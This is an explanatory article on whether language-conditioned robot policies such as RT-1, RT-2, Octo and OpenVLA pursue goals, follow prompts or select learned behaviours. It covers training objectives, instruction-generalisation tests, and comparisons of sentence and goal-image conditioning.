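# Robot and game agents that take instructions in words: do they pursue goals, follow prompts, or select learned behaviours?

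## How a policy takes a goal in words, and three accounts of what the words do

Robot and game agents that take instructions in words are neural networks that receive images and a sentence, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and output movements or key presses. Examples include Google's RT-1 from 2022, which controls a robot arm on wheels in office kitchens, and Google DeepMind's SIMA, which plays video games. Engineers train these networks mostly on recordings of people doing tasks, each paired with a written instruction. One network can then handle many tasks, and a user switches tasks by typing a new sentence.

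The sentence might be the agent's goal, but it might equally work like the prompt to a chatbot, or like the label on a button that starts a stored routine. These accounts lead to different expectations about what happens when someone types a sentence that training never covered. The matter is still open. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) called it unclear how firmly such systems connect words to what the camera shows.

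### The policy and its inputs

Take a robot arm over a kitchen table on which lie a carrot, a knife and a plate. In every training recording from this table, the operator moved the carrot to the plate, with the carrot near the left edge and the knife near the right. At other tables, where the knife lay in the middle, operators put knives on plates, and they also pushed cups to the edge. Nobody ever peeled anything. (The carrot and plate come from Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*; the rest of the scene is made up.)

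A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes next. The observation, o, consists of images from one or more cameras, usually with the positions of the robot's joints. The action, a, is a small command, such as "move the gripper one centimetre left" or "close the fingers". An instruction-conditioned policy also takes a sentence, ℓ, and π(a | o, ℓ) is the probability it gives to action a when it observes o under instruction ℓ. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is an instruction-conditioned policy built by further training a model that has already learned from images and text. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes a VLA's usual output as a chunk, which is a short run of actions.

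The policy receives the same instruction ℓ at every step, and only the observation o changes (*When Does Language Matter?*, 2026). When the carrot is already on the plate, the instruction is still "put the carrot on the plate", so any sign that the task is finished has to come from the images. Few systems have much memory of earlier steps to help. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recommends starting with current images, language and robot state, and adding history only where a task needs it, because long histories slow the system down and can teach it cues that do not cause the correct action.

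### Copying a demonstrator

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the actions that a demonstrator took. The objective is:

maximise E[ Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ) ]

Here aₜ is the action the operator took at step t, oₜ is what the robot observed at that step, and ℓ is the instruction attached to the recording. The sum Σₜ runs over the steps of one recording, and E averages over all recordings in the dataset. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise this average. Because of the logarithm, the sum falls sharply when the network gives the operator's action a very low probability. A probability of 0.5 contributes about −0.7 to the sum, and 0.01 contributes about −4.6. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, trained a simulated arm this way, and *Long-VLA* (2025) gives the same objective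 for a vision-language-action model.

Several recent systems, including Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, use a variant called flow matching. The network learns which direction to move random noise, in small steps, to turn it into the demonstrated action. The training formula is different, but the network still learns to reproduce what the operator did.

The objective doesn't measure where the carrot ends up. If an operator accidentally dropped the carrot and the recording stayed in the dataset with its label, training would push the policy to imitate the drop as strongly as it would a clean placement.

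### Reward for reaching a goal

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one policy by reward to reach whichever goal comes in as an input. The policy takes the state s of the world and a goal g, and the objective is:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, g) ]

The reward r(sₜ, aₜ, g) depends on the goal. In the simplest case, it is 1 at the moment the agent reaches g and 0 otherwise. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.98, reaching the goal after 20 steps is worth about 0.67 and after 100 steps about 0.13, so training favours quick routes. E averages over starting states, goals and the randomness in each attempt. The formula scores the agent's own actions without comparing them to a demonstrator's, so a route that reaches the goal counts in full even if no person ever took it.

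The modern form of the idea comes from Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, although Lynch and Sermanet trace the ambition of reaching any goal on command back to Leslie Kaelbling's work of 1993. A value function estimates how much discounted reward an agent can expect from a given state. Earlier systems learned a separate one for every goal, but Schaul and colleagues trained a single function V(s, g), which takes the goal as a second input and can therefore estimate values for goals it was not trained on. In one version, two networks turn the state and the goal into separate lists of numbers, and the value is the product of the two lists. When they trained such a function on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, it also guided an agent to goals in the fourth.

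That last result depended on the goals in the maze being states, so the function could represent a goal with the same features as a place the agent had already visited. A sentence shares no features with a camera image, so the connection between "carrot" and an orange shape on the left has to come from labelled data or from earlier training on text and images.

### Hindsight relabelling, and how sentences came in

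Goal-conditioned training is difficult in practice because an agent that never reaches its goal never receives an informative reward. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a string of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the string matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so random flipping will practically never produce the right one.

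Their remedy was hindsight relabelling, which means labelling a recorded behaviour afterwards with the goal it happened to reach. They compare it to a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored had the net been further to the right, so a learner can store it as a successful example of that other task. When an attempt aimed at g ends in some other state, the algorithm stores it twice, once with g as the goal and once with the state it actually reached. The swap is legitimate because the goal affects only which actions the agent picks, not how the world responds to them. On the bit strings, a standard learning algorithm worked on up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. The method is still in use, and *GCHR* (2025) builds on it by drawing the substitute goals from states that the agent reached later in the same attempt.

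Relabelling requires finding, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies. This is trivial when goals are states or pictures of states, but when goals are sentences, a person has to do it. Lynch and Sermanet recorded operators playing freely with a simulated arm in a room with a door, a drawer, a block and buttons, and cut the recordings into windows of one to two seconds. Each window's final image automatically became its goal. For fewer than 1% of the windows, untrained annotators also watched the video and wrote the instruction that would take the agent "from first frame to last frame". One network translated goal images into lists of numbers, another translated sentences into lists of the same kind, and a single policy learned from both.

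The sentences worked about as well as the images. Across 18 tasks, the policy succeeded 68.6% of the time with text, while a policy that took goal images succeeded 66.4% of the time. On chains of four instructions, the figures were 52.1% with text and 53.0% with images.

Researchers working on instruction-following robots thus took the language of goals from reinforcement learning, along with the practice of labelling behaviour after the fact, but they did not adopt the reward. Lynch and Sermanet trained by behaviour cloning and noted that their method gives the policy no way to improve on its own. They relied instead on varied data. With equal amounts of data, a policy trained on free play succeeded on 47.1% of instructions, against 20.0% for one trained on tidy demonstrations of the test tasks themselves. The play-trained policies also tended to recover from a failed first attempt, while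 small errors accumulated in the others. A policy trained by imitation can evidently behave as though it were trying again, provided that the recordings include enough situations from which to retry.

### Prompting a language model

Prompting a language model means giving it a text and letting it continue. Training is over by then, and as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, the model's parameters stay frozen, so everything particular to the task has to come from the text. A prompt may just describe the task, which researchers call zero-shot use, or include a few worked examples, which they call few-shot use. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, made the method famous by running one unmodified model on many tasks specified purely in text. Prompting is attractive because it draws on knowledge already in the model, and the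 survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) treats making better use of that knowledge as a key point of the method. For example, a user can ask for a limerick about tax law even though nobody trained the model on that task.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes two ways that examples in a prompt can help a model. The model may recognise a task it already learned in pretraining, such as judging whether a film review is favourable, or it may learn a new mapping from the examples themselves. Recognition is close to selecting from a set of known tasks, so following a prompt and selecting a learned behaviour can overlap.

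### Five kinds of new instruction

Success on the training tasks is little evidence of what the words do. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, explain why with conditional entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty about one thing remains once another is known. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, the instruction alone leaves almost no uncertainty about which task is meant, and the same is true of the scene alone in all but one group of tasks. A policy could therefore reproduce the demonstrations without working out how the sentence applies to the objects in view. Differences in what the words do show up when a policy is given new instructions, of which there are several kinds.

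A **paraphrase**, such as "place the carrot onto the plate", changes only the wording of an instruction. A useful test from Gao and colleagues is whether an expert following the new instruction would act differently. In this example, the expert would act the same way.

A **new object name** is a name that never occurs in the robot's training instructions, such as "root vegetable" in "put the root vegetable on the plate", or "zucchini" in "put the zucchini on the plate" when someone has put a zucchini on the table. There is no sharp line between a new object name and a paraphrase. For example, *APT* (2026) replaces "red tea bag" with "red tea pouch", which tests a new noun for a familiar object.

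A **new combination** is an instruction that pairs a verb and an object that both appear in the training data, but never together. For example, the arm has pushed cups and lifted carrots in training, and the user types "push the carrot to the edge".

A **counterfactual instruction** is feasible but calls for a different action from the one usually taken in that scene in the training data. For example, "Put the knife on the plate" is counterfactual at a table where operators always moved the carrot, even though they put the knife on the plate at other tables. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) builds a benchmark from such instructions, keeping familiar layouts and asking for tasks that training covered rarely or never. Chen and colleagues also count the reverse case as counterfactual, in which the instruction stays the same and the objects swap positions.

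A **new skill** needs a movement that no recording contains, as in "peel the carrot".

One request can belong to more than one kind. "Push the carrot to the edge" is a new combination wherever the user types it, and at this table it is also counterfactual. The overlap matters for testing because a fair test of a new name has to use a request for something other than the habitual action. At a table where the arm has only ever moved carrots to plates, "put the root vegetable on the plate" will succeed even if the policy can't interpret the words.

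### Three accounts and what they predict

On the **goal account**, the sentence specifies an outcome, and at each step the policy chooses an action that makes that outcome more likely from the current state. This is a claim about how the trained policy behaves. It does not require training by reward, because operators pursue goals, and a policy that imitates them well enough might too.

On the **prompt account**, the sentence draws on general knowledge the network learned from text and images before any training on robot data, and this knowledge shapes the movements. The account best fits vision-language-action models and general language models that control robots. It explains little about a policy without such pretraining.

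On the **selector account**, the sentence picks one of the behaviours that the policy learned from its recordings. In Chen and colleagues' idealised formula, the policy finds the training instruction nearest to the new one, k(ℓ), and acts according to π(a | k(ℓ)). They contrast this with a grounded policy, which first finds the thing in the current scene that the sentence refers to and then acts on it. The goal and prompt accounts both need this grounding, but the selector account doesn't. A selector still doesn't have to replay a fixed path, because the behaviour it picks may include visual feedback that lets the gripper follow a carrot that has slid a little.

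| What changes | Goal account | Prompt account | Selector account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Carrot on plate | Carrot on plate, though wording may affect how well | Carrot on plate |
| New object name | Works if the policy can tell which object the name means | Works if the name is common in web text and images | Works only if the nearest known instruction happens to fit |
| New combination | Finds movements that bring the carrot to the edge | Usually works, since the phrase makes sense as a whole | Lifts the carrot to the plate, or pushes as if at a cup |
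| Counterfactual instruction | Knife on plate, wherever the knife lies | Knife on plate, if the words outweigh the familiar scene | A familiar movement, often to the wrong object or place |
| New skill | Tries to reach the outcome with the movements it has | Relevant knowledge but no matching movement; detailed wording may help | The nearest familiar skill, such as picking up the carrot |
| Disturbance in mid-task | Starts again from the new situation, even an unfamiliar one | Does what would plausibly come next from the new view | Follows small shifts; after large ones, continues the old behaviour or stalls |

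Success on paraphrased instructions can't distinguish the three accounts, because it would follow from any of them. When Lynch and Sermanet fed instructions through a pretrained language model, success on about 15,000 unfamiliar synonym instructions rose from 37.6% to 60.2%. They stressed that this only gave users more ways to trigger "the same fixed set of behaviors".

Counterfactual instructions are much more informative, particularly if the experimenter records where the arm goes as well as whether it succeeds. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) record where the gripper first closes. On the kitchen table, "put the knife on the plate" could send it to three places. If it closes at the left edge, on the carrot, the changed words made no difference. This is the vision shortcut, which fits none of the three accounts. The policy chooses its action from the scene alone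 because the scene already revealed the task in the training data. If the gripper closes in the middle of the table, where knives lay in other recordings, the words made a difference, but only by sending it to a familiar place, as the selector account predicts. If it closes at the right edge, it has found the knife. Both the goal account and the prompt account predict this, so the result does not decide between them.

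Disturbances help with that remaining choice, but small ones are weak tests. If the carrot is moved five centimetres while the arm reaches for it, ordinary visual feedback can correct for the change under any of the accounts. Knocking the carrot off the plate after a successful placement is a stronger test, because a policy that pursues the outcome should go back for it, while one that continues a plausible course of action may not. The experimenter can also put the carrot on the plate before the arm starts. Under the goal account nothing is left to do, but a selector would be expected to carry out the learned movements anyway.

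The accounts can overlap. A system that selects from thousands of learned behaviours, each with good visual feedback, would look much like one that pursues goals on any table that resembles those in its recordings. One system may also fit different accounts for different requests, or within a single request, as when it uses knowledge from the web to identify a zucchini and then runs a stock movement to lift it.

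### Retargetability

How far words can redirect a system is a separate question from how they redirect it. Retargetability is how widely a system's outcomes can change when one input changes and everything else in the system stays fixed. For an instruction-conditioned policy, that input is the instruction ℓ, and the network and the scene stay fixed.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define retargetability without reference to goals or reasoning. They write p(X | θ) for the probability that a decision procedure brings about an outcome in the set X when its adjustable input is θ. The procedure is retargetable from a set A to a set B if some fixed reshuffling of the input turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. Their main concern is training processes, where the adjustable input is the reward function. An agent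 that always picks the outcome with the highest utility satisfies the definition. So does a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks A on a 1 and B on anything else. This rule is a small selector and maximises nothing. A procedure that picks A whatever the number is not retargetable to B.

The essay *The ground of optimization* requires more. It describes systems that move towards a small set of target states from many starting points, even when disturbed on the way. Such a system is retargetable if a tiny change gives it a different target and it still behaves this way. A robot that carries a vase to a set location is retargetable, since changing a few entries in its memory makes it take the vase somewhere else. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is not, because no comparably small change will make it roll to another spot.

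A robot arm that stores a separate routine for each of a hundred sentences can thus be highly retargetable in Turner and Tadepalli's sense. It meets the essay's standard only to the extent that each routine still achieves its end after someone has moved the carrot.

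## RT-1 and RT-2: the same robot data without and with a web-trained model

Google's RT-1, built in 2022, and RT-2, built in 2023, come close to a controlled comparison of what web pretraining adds to a robot. RT-1 learned from about 130,000 recordings made in office kitchens. RT-2 learned from nearly the same recordings, but its network had already learned from images and text on the web. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced their latest successor, released in November 2026, as Google's most capable vision-language-action model. According to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026), most of the robots from the boom that followed run on models with the same basic architecture as RT-2.

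### One instruction through RT-1

*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) used robots with one arm, a two-fingered gripper and a wheeled base. Over 17 months, operators used virtual-reality controllers to steer 13 of them through kitchen tasks. The recordings cover 744 instructions, built from a few verbs and many nouns. Of these, 337 ask the robot to move one object near another, as in "move pepsi can near rxbar blueberry", and another 292 ask it to pick something up from a surface or container. Only three ask it to open a drawer.

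Before each RT-1 recording, software chose the instruction and told the operator how to rearrange the scene. A counter with a sponge, an apple and a can could therefore go with many instructions, unlike a table where operators only ever moved the carrot. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) shows how much this matters with results from a small policy retrained without language input. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene does not reveal the task, success fell from 95.8% to 9.2%. It fell by at most 11.2 points on the other LIBERO groups and rose slightly on a benchmark where every scene reveals its task. RT-1's developers ran no such test, but randomising the counters made the task hard to infer without the instruction.

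When a user types "move sponge near apple", an instruction kept out of training, a pretrained language network called the Universal Sentence Encoder turns the whole sentence into a single list of numbers. The list has 512 entries in the released data, according to TensorFlow's *fractal20220817 data*. The rest of the model receives only these numbers, so they must encode which object moves and which stays put.

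Meanwhile, the six most recent camera images go through an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An image network of this type computes feature maps, which are grids that record how strongly some visual pattern is present in each part of the picture. The sentence comes in at this point, through a method called FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation), which Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, developed for answering questions about images. For each feature map F, a small layer computes two numbers from the sentence and applies them to the whole grid:

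F′ = γ(ℓ) · F + β(ℓ)

The scale γ makes a feature stronger or weaker, and the shift β raises or lowers it everywhere. In an invented example, one map responds to round red shapes, with a value of 2 where the apple is and 0.1 elsewhere. If "move sponge near apple" gives γ = 1.5 and β = 0, the values become 3 and 0.15. If "pick green can" gives γ = 0 and β = 0, every value becomes 0, and later layers get no information about the apple from this map.

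Because γ and β are the same at every location, the sentence can't directly single out a spot on the counter, but it can make the spot stand out indirectly by strengthening the features found there. Perez and colleagues found that their network based its answers mostly on the areas of the picture around the objects in the question.

RT-1's FiLM layers start with γ = 1 and β = 0, so at first they have no effect on the pretrained image network. *FRAM* (2026) still uses FiLM but writes the scale as 1 + γ, which leaves the input unscaled when γ is 0. Newer policies may depend less on FiLM, since *JEPA Dots* (2026) reports the same overall success rate, 81.9%, with and without it, although it helped on some individual tasks.

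The image network outputs a 9-by-9 grid, or 81 tokens, the units a transformer (the type of network behind language models) takes in. RT-1 compresses these to 8 tokens per image, and a small transformer processes the 48 tokens from all six images. It outputs 11 values. Seven control the arm and gripper, three control the base, and the last switches between controlling the arm, controlling the base and ending the attempt. For each value, the transformer picks one of 256 evenly spaced steps between a minimum and a maximum.

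These discretised action tokens let the network split its probability evenly between passing a can on the left and passing it on the right. A bell curve over positions would peak in the middle, at the can. When the developers used a bell curve instead of tokens, success on trained instructions fell from 97% to 68%. After each action, the network receives a new image and repeats the cycle, three times a second, until it ends the attempt or time runs out.

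Brohan and colleagues describe the aim in reinforcement learning terms, with a reward of 1 if the robot carried out the instruction and 0 if it didn't. But they train the model with plain behaviour cloning, and success plays a part only in that every recording in the dataset shows a successful attempt.

### New sentences made of old parts

RT-1 succeeded on 97% of the instructions it had trained on and 76% of unseen ones. It completed 83% of tasks on cluttered counters and 59% of tasks against new backgrounds, such as a patterned tablecloth or a different kitchen. Two earlier designs retrained on the same recordings did worse on the unseen instructions, with Gato succeeding on 52% and BC-Z on 19%.

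The "unseen" instructions are all new combinations, in the terms of the previous section, of skills and objects that appear in the training data. The team removed 53 instructions from that data, including "pick sponge", "place pepsi can upright" and "move sponge near apple", and made sure that each skill and each object still appeared in other instructions. According to the paper's main text, the team tested only 21 of the 53. The scores for unseen instructions are all multiples of one twenty-first, which suggests a single trial per instruction. A result of 16 successes out of 21 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 53% to 92%.

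Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the selector account. If RT-1 only carried out the nearest training instruction, it might respond to "move sponge near apple" by moving the sponge to the can. With few objects on the counter, some trials could succeed by luck, but it is unlikely that three quarters of them would. RT-1 seems to handle the verb and the nouns separately, at least to some extent.

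An experiment with simulated data shows how limited that separation was. The team added simulated recordings of a robot picking up objects that didn't appear in any real recording, then tested RT-1 on the real objects. Its success rate at picking them up rose from 23% to 87%, but its success rate at moving one of them near something else rose only from 7% to 33%. RT-1 had plenty of practice at moving other things and could evidently recognise and grasp these objects, yet it often failed to move them as instructed. In the main test, by contrast, most objects had already appeared with several verbs in the training data.

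Variety in the instructions also mattered a good deal. When the team dropped the quarter of the instructions with the fewest recordings, they lost only 3% of the data, but average success across unseen instructions, clutter and new backgrounds fell from 73% to 54%. Removing half of the recordings while keeping every instruction lowered the average about as much, to 50%.

### Actions written as text

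RT-2 began as a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) used two of Google's models, PaLI-X (with 5 or 55 billion parameters) and PaLM-E (with 12 billion). RT-1 has 35 million parameters. They wrote each movement as text instead of adding a new component to produce movements. The model takes in a camera image and a question asking what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction, and outputs a string of eight whole numbers.

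For the request "Bring me a drink", one version of RT-2 produced this string:

1 143 129 123 145 114 115 127

The first number encodes whether to end the attempt. All the strings printed in the paper begin with 1, even at the start of a task, so 1 presumably means "carry on". The next three numbers encode how far to move the gripper along three axes, the three after that how far to rotate it, and the last how far to open it. As in RT-1, each number is one of 256 steps within a fixed range. If that range were 10 centimetres in either direction (the paper doesn't give the real limits), each step would cover about 0.08 centimetres. Then 143 would move the gripper 1.2 centimetres along the first axis, 129 would move it 0.1 centimetres along the second, and 123 would move it 0.35 centimetres backwards along the third. The largest version ran in a data centre and produced one to three strings a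 second.

PaLI-X already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the team used those tokens to represent actions. PaLM-E did not, so the team gave new meanings to its 256 least used tokens. The team trained both models with the usual language-model objective of predicting the next token, which amounts to behaviour cloning when the tokens are an operator's actions.

This format lets one network, with all its parameters shared, train on captions, questions about pictures and robot movements at once. The team calls this co-fine-tuning. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E, and the rest was the web data on which the models had originally trained. A model fine-tuned only on robot data may lose some of the concepts it learned earlier, which RT-2 was supposed to bring to the robot.

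### Trials with new objects, places and symbols

On familiar instructions, web pretraining made little difference. RT-1 scored 92% in the new round of tests, and the two large versions of RT-2 scored 91% and 93%. The scores diverged when the team changed the objects, the background or the whole environment. The team also tested MOO, in which a vision-language model marks the relevant object with a single coloured pixel and a policy like RT-1 controls the robot.

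| Success rate (%) | RT-1 | MOO | RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55B) | RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained instructions | 92 | 75 | 91 | 93 |
| New objects, easier | 31 | 58 | 70 | 84 |
| New objects, harder | 43 | 48 | 62 | 76 |
| New backgrounds, easier | 71 | 38 | 96 | 75 |
| New backgrounds, harder | 9 | 41 | 48 | 71 |
| New environments, easier | 26 | 19 | 63 | 36 |
| New environments, harder | 14 | 3 | 35 | 33 |
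| Average of the six new conditions | 32 | 35 | 62 | 62 |

The categories overlap. The harder backgrounds also came with new objects, such as an egg separator and a wrist watch, and the harder environment was an office desk where instructions mentioned staplers and keyboards. RT-1's fall from 71% on the easier backgrounds to 9% on the harder ones therefore reflects unfamiliar objects as well as unfamiliar surroundings. Oddly, RT-1 did better on the harder new objects than on the easier ones, possibly because the instructions differed. The instructions for the harder objects all ask the robot only to pick something up, which can succeed if the gripper happens to close on the right object. Most of the instructions for the easier objects ask it to move one named object near another.

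A second set of trials used instructions that a model could not have learned to understand from the robot recordings alone. Some referred to symbols ("push coke can on top of heart"), some needed a bit of reasoning ("move banana near the sum of two plus one") or another language ("mueve la manzana al vaso verde"), and some referred to people in photographs. The PaLI-X version of RT-2 succeeded on 82% of the symbol tasks, 46% of the reasoning tasks and 53% of the tasks with people, compared with 16%, 16% and 20% for RT-1. The PaLM-E version did about as well as the PaLI-X version on reasoning, and better on arithmetic, but reached only 36% on symbols. Training on web data evidently didn't guarantee that a model could use everything it had learned from that data to control a robot arm.

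The best-known of these instructions is "move coke can to taylor swift". Lee recounts that Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2, told an interviewer this was the moment it "clicked" for the team that knowledge from the internet could connect to robot motions. RT-2 succeeded in only 8 of 15 celebrity trials, five for each of three instructions. A robot that carried the can at random to one of the three celebrity photos on the counter would succeed in about 5. The symbol trials are much stronger evidence. When the instruction was to move the can near an X, a 3 or a Y, the PaLI-X version succeeded in 93% of trials and RT-1 in 27%.

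RT-2 is also hundreds of times larger than RT-1 and has a different architecture, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of web data. The ablations (versions with one ingredient changed or removed) isolate it better. A 5-billion-parameter PaLI-X network trained from scratch on robot data averaged 9% across the six new conditions. The same network averaged 42% when it was pretrained on web data, and 44% when web data also stayed in the mixture during robot training. Keeping web data in the mixture helped the 55-billion-parameter network more, raising its average from 52% to 63%.

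Co-fine-tuning helped the smaller network almost entirely on the easier new objects, where success rose from 24% to 60%. On new backgrounds, the network did worse. This pattern makes sense if the web data mainly preserved the link between nouns and what things look like. However, the large network improved more evenly, and each figure comes from too few trials to be reliable on its own.

RT-1 also used pretrained components. Its sentence encoder had learned from text and its image network from labelled photographs. Without the pretraining on photographs, its success on unseen instructions dropped from 76% to 43%. RT-2 added pretraining on pictures and sentences together, at a far larger scale.

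### New references, old motions

Web pretraining greatly widened what the words in an instruction could refer to. But Brohan and colleagues write that the robot learned no new motions from the web data, and that its physical skills stayed within the range of the robot recordings. They report that RT-2 did poorly at tasks such as wiping with a towel, using tools, folding, and grasping an object by its handle.

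The RT-2 paper's clearest examples come from a smaller version of the model that pushed objects around a table, after training on recordings that involved only a few kinds of block. When asked to push a pen, the robot pushed it and the pen rolled off the table. When asked to push a banana, it made contact too far from the banana's centre of mass. The model had connected both words to the right objects, but it pushed the objects as if they were blocks.

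Google's *Speaking robot*, which introduced RT-2 to a general audience, gave the model more credit, saying it had an idea of how to throw away trash although nobody had trained it to do so. The two statements are compatible if "throwing away" means picking up a crisp packet and letting go of it over a bin. RT-1's data included 84 instructions for placing objects into containers, so the robot data already covered the movement, and the web data added the idea that an empty packet is trash and belongs in the bin. Similarly, in another of the paper's examples, RT-2 chose a rock when someone asked for an improvised hammer. It was picking up an object, as it had done thousands of times in training, and nobody reported that it could hammer.

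Later work at Google measures the two abilities separately. The 85 test tasks in *Gemini Robotics* (2025) include one group with reworded or translated instructions and another that requires adapted movements. Tool use remained difficult for a long time. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese press report on Gemini Robotics 2.5, the new model sweeps rubbish into a dustpan with a brush in 52% of attempts, while Google's baseline, an earlier model, never succeeded.

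### What the pair shows about the three accounts

The prompt account gets the most support. RT-2 responded correctly to Spanish sentences, numerals and logos that had no counterpart in the robot data, and the same network did very badly without web pretraining. With new skills, the model had relevant knowledge but no matching movement, as the account predicted. RT-2 only partly resembles a chatbot, though. A chatbot's pretraining data is full of text, which is what it produces, but RT-2's contained no robot movements. Its general knowledge affected where the gripper went but hardly affected how it moved.

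That is still compatible with a looser selector account, in which the sentence selects one of a few kinds of movement and general knowledge determines which objects it applies to. One version of RT-2 visibly does something close to this. After a little extra training, it wrote a short plan before each action. For "I'm hungry", the plan was "pick rxbar chocolate", and for "Move the green objects together", it was "move green can near green rice chip bag". Both plans are worded like the labels on the robot recordings, so the model had translated an open-ended request into a familiar instruction and then carried it out. The paper gives these only as examples and doesn't report success rates for them. The ordinary versions of RT-2 wrote no plans, so they may have worked differently inside.

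The goal account remains largely untested. Both systems must judge from the images when to end an attempt, which might involve checking whether a goal has been reached, but a network can also learn to stop where operators usually stopped. Neither paper reports trials in which someone moved the sponge away from the apple after the robot put it there, or in which the sponge was already in place at the start. The papers also give success rates without recording where the arm went when it failed.

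These kitchens also had no habitual task that a new instruction would have to override. RT-2 could find the heart or the photograph when its training had not favoured any other object on the counter. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that later policies that had learned to associate a particular object with a particular scene mostly went for that object even when the instruction named another.

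## Octo and OpenVLA: instructions compared with goal images, and tests of language grounding

Outside researchers could not download or retrain RT-2. In 2024, groups based mainly at Berkeley and Stanford released two models that anyone could download and retrain, Octo in May and OpenVLA in June. Octo accepts either a sentence or a picture of the finished task, so researchers can give it the same task both ways and compare how well the arm does. OpenVLA accepts only sentences, but its developers ran paired tests in which they left every object in place, changed the instruction, and checked which object the arm went for.

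Octo and OpenVLA learned from the same pool of recordings. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into more than a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot. Most of the recordings show a robot picking something up and putting it down. The researchers also retrained Google's two designs on part of the data, producing RT-1-X (35 million parameters) and RT-2-X (55 billion). Octo's and OpenVLA's developers compared their own models with these two.

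### How Octo takes either input

In *Octo*, Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 93 million parameters on 800,000 of these recordings. A pretrained language network turns an instruction into 16 tokens. A goal image is a photograph of the scene as it should look at the end. A few small layers process it and divide it into patches, with one token per patch, as they do for the camera's current view. The task tokens, whether from an instruction or a goal image, go at the front of the sequence, where all later tokens can draw on them. The rest of the network is the same for both kinds of task.

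Hindsight relabelling supplies goal images for the 800,000 recordings. The software picks a random later frame from the same recording and uses it as the goal. If an operator moved a carrot to a plate, the goal might be the last frame, or one in which the gripper still holds the carrot. During training the software randomly hides either the written instruction or the goal image, so the network learns to act on each alone. Recordings without a written instruction always use the goal image.

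The transformer condenses all of this into a list of numbers, e, and a small network called a diffusion head turns e into a short run of actions. The head starts from pure random noise and cleans it up in 20 steps:

xᵏ⁻¹ = α(xᵏ − γ ε(xᵏ, e, k) + fresh noise)

Here xᵏ is the partly cleaned action with k steps left, and ε is the network's estimate of the remaining noise. The preset numbers α and γ control the size of each correction. To train the head, the software adds noise to the action an operator took, and the network learns to predict that noise. This is still behaviour cloning. Because the starting noise varies, the head, like RT-1's action tokens, can produce different routes around an obstacle without averaging them. In tests of a smaller Octo, the diffusion head reached 83%. A head that predicts one average action reached 35%, and one that picks among 256 values, as RT-1 does, reached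 18% and often missed the grasp.

### The same tasks with a sentence and with a goal image

Three overlapping teams at Berkeley have compared sentences with goal images on a WidowX, a cheap robot arm. One is Ghosh and colleagues. Another is Walke, Black and colleagues (2023), who recorded about 60,000 attempts at tasks in toy kitchens and similar settings for *BridgeData V2*. The third is Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023), who wrote *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*.

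| Success rate (%) | Sentence | Goal image |
|---|---|---|
| Octo, two familiar tasks | 50 | about 75 |
| Walke and colleagues, eight trained tasks | 23 (RT-1: 49) | 49 |
| Walke and colleagues, six unseen tasks | 8 (RT-1: 50) | 60 |
| Black and colleagues, familiar scene | 63 | 83 |
| Black and colleagues, slippery bell pepper | 20 | 5 |
| Black and colleagues, unfamiliar table | 18 | 78 |

The Octo result is the most direct comparison, because one network received both inputs, but it is also the least reliable. Ghosh and colleagues report a success rate 25% higher with goal images, and the project's website, *Octo*, gives a rate of 50% with sentences. They seem to mean percentage points, because their reported 29% lead over RT-1-X fits the figures only if it is in points. With ten trials of each of two tasks, that would be 15 successes with goal images and 10 with sentences, a difference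 that chance could easily produce. Another table in the paper gives the smaller Octo model an 85% success rate with sentences on the same two tasks, so conditions probably differed between rounds of testing.

Walke and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train one simple policy with goal images and a similar one with sentences, and the goal-image policy succeeded far more often. However, they also trained RT-1 on the recordings, and with sentences alone it matched the goal-image policy's success rate on trained tasks. RT-1 had larger images and a history of recent frames, so the comparison was uneven, but evidently using sentences instead of goal images need not lower success much.

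Three of the six unseen tasks used familiar objects in a new setting, and on these RT-1 averaged 83% and the goal-image policy 70%. On the other three, which used unfamiliar objects, RT-1 averaged 17% and the goal-image policy 50%. For example, RT-1 never put a marker in a bowl, while the goal-image policy did so in six of ten trials. Walke and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, which never connect the new objects' names to anything. That can't be the whole explanation, because both sentence-driven policies also scored zero at putting corn in a pot, a trained task.

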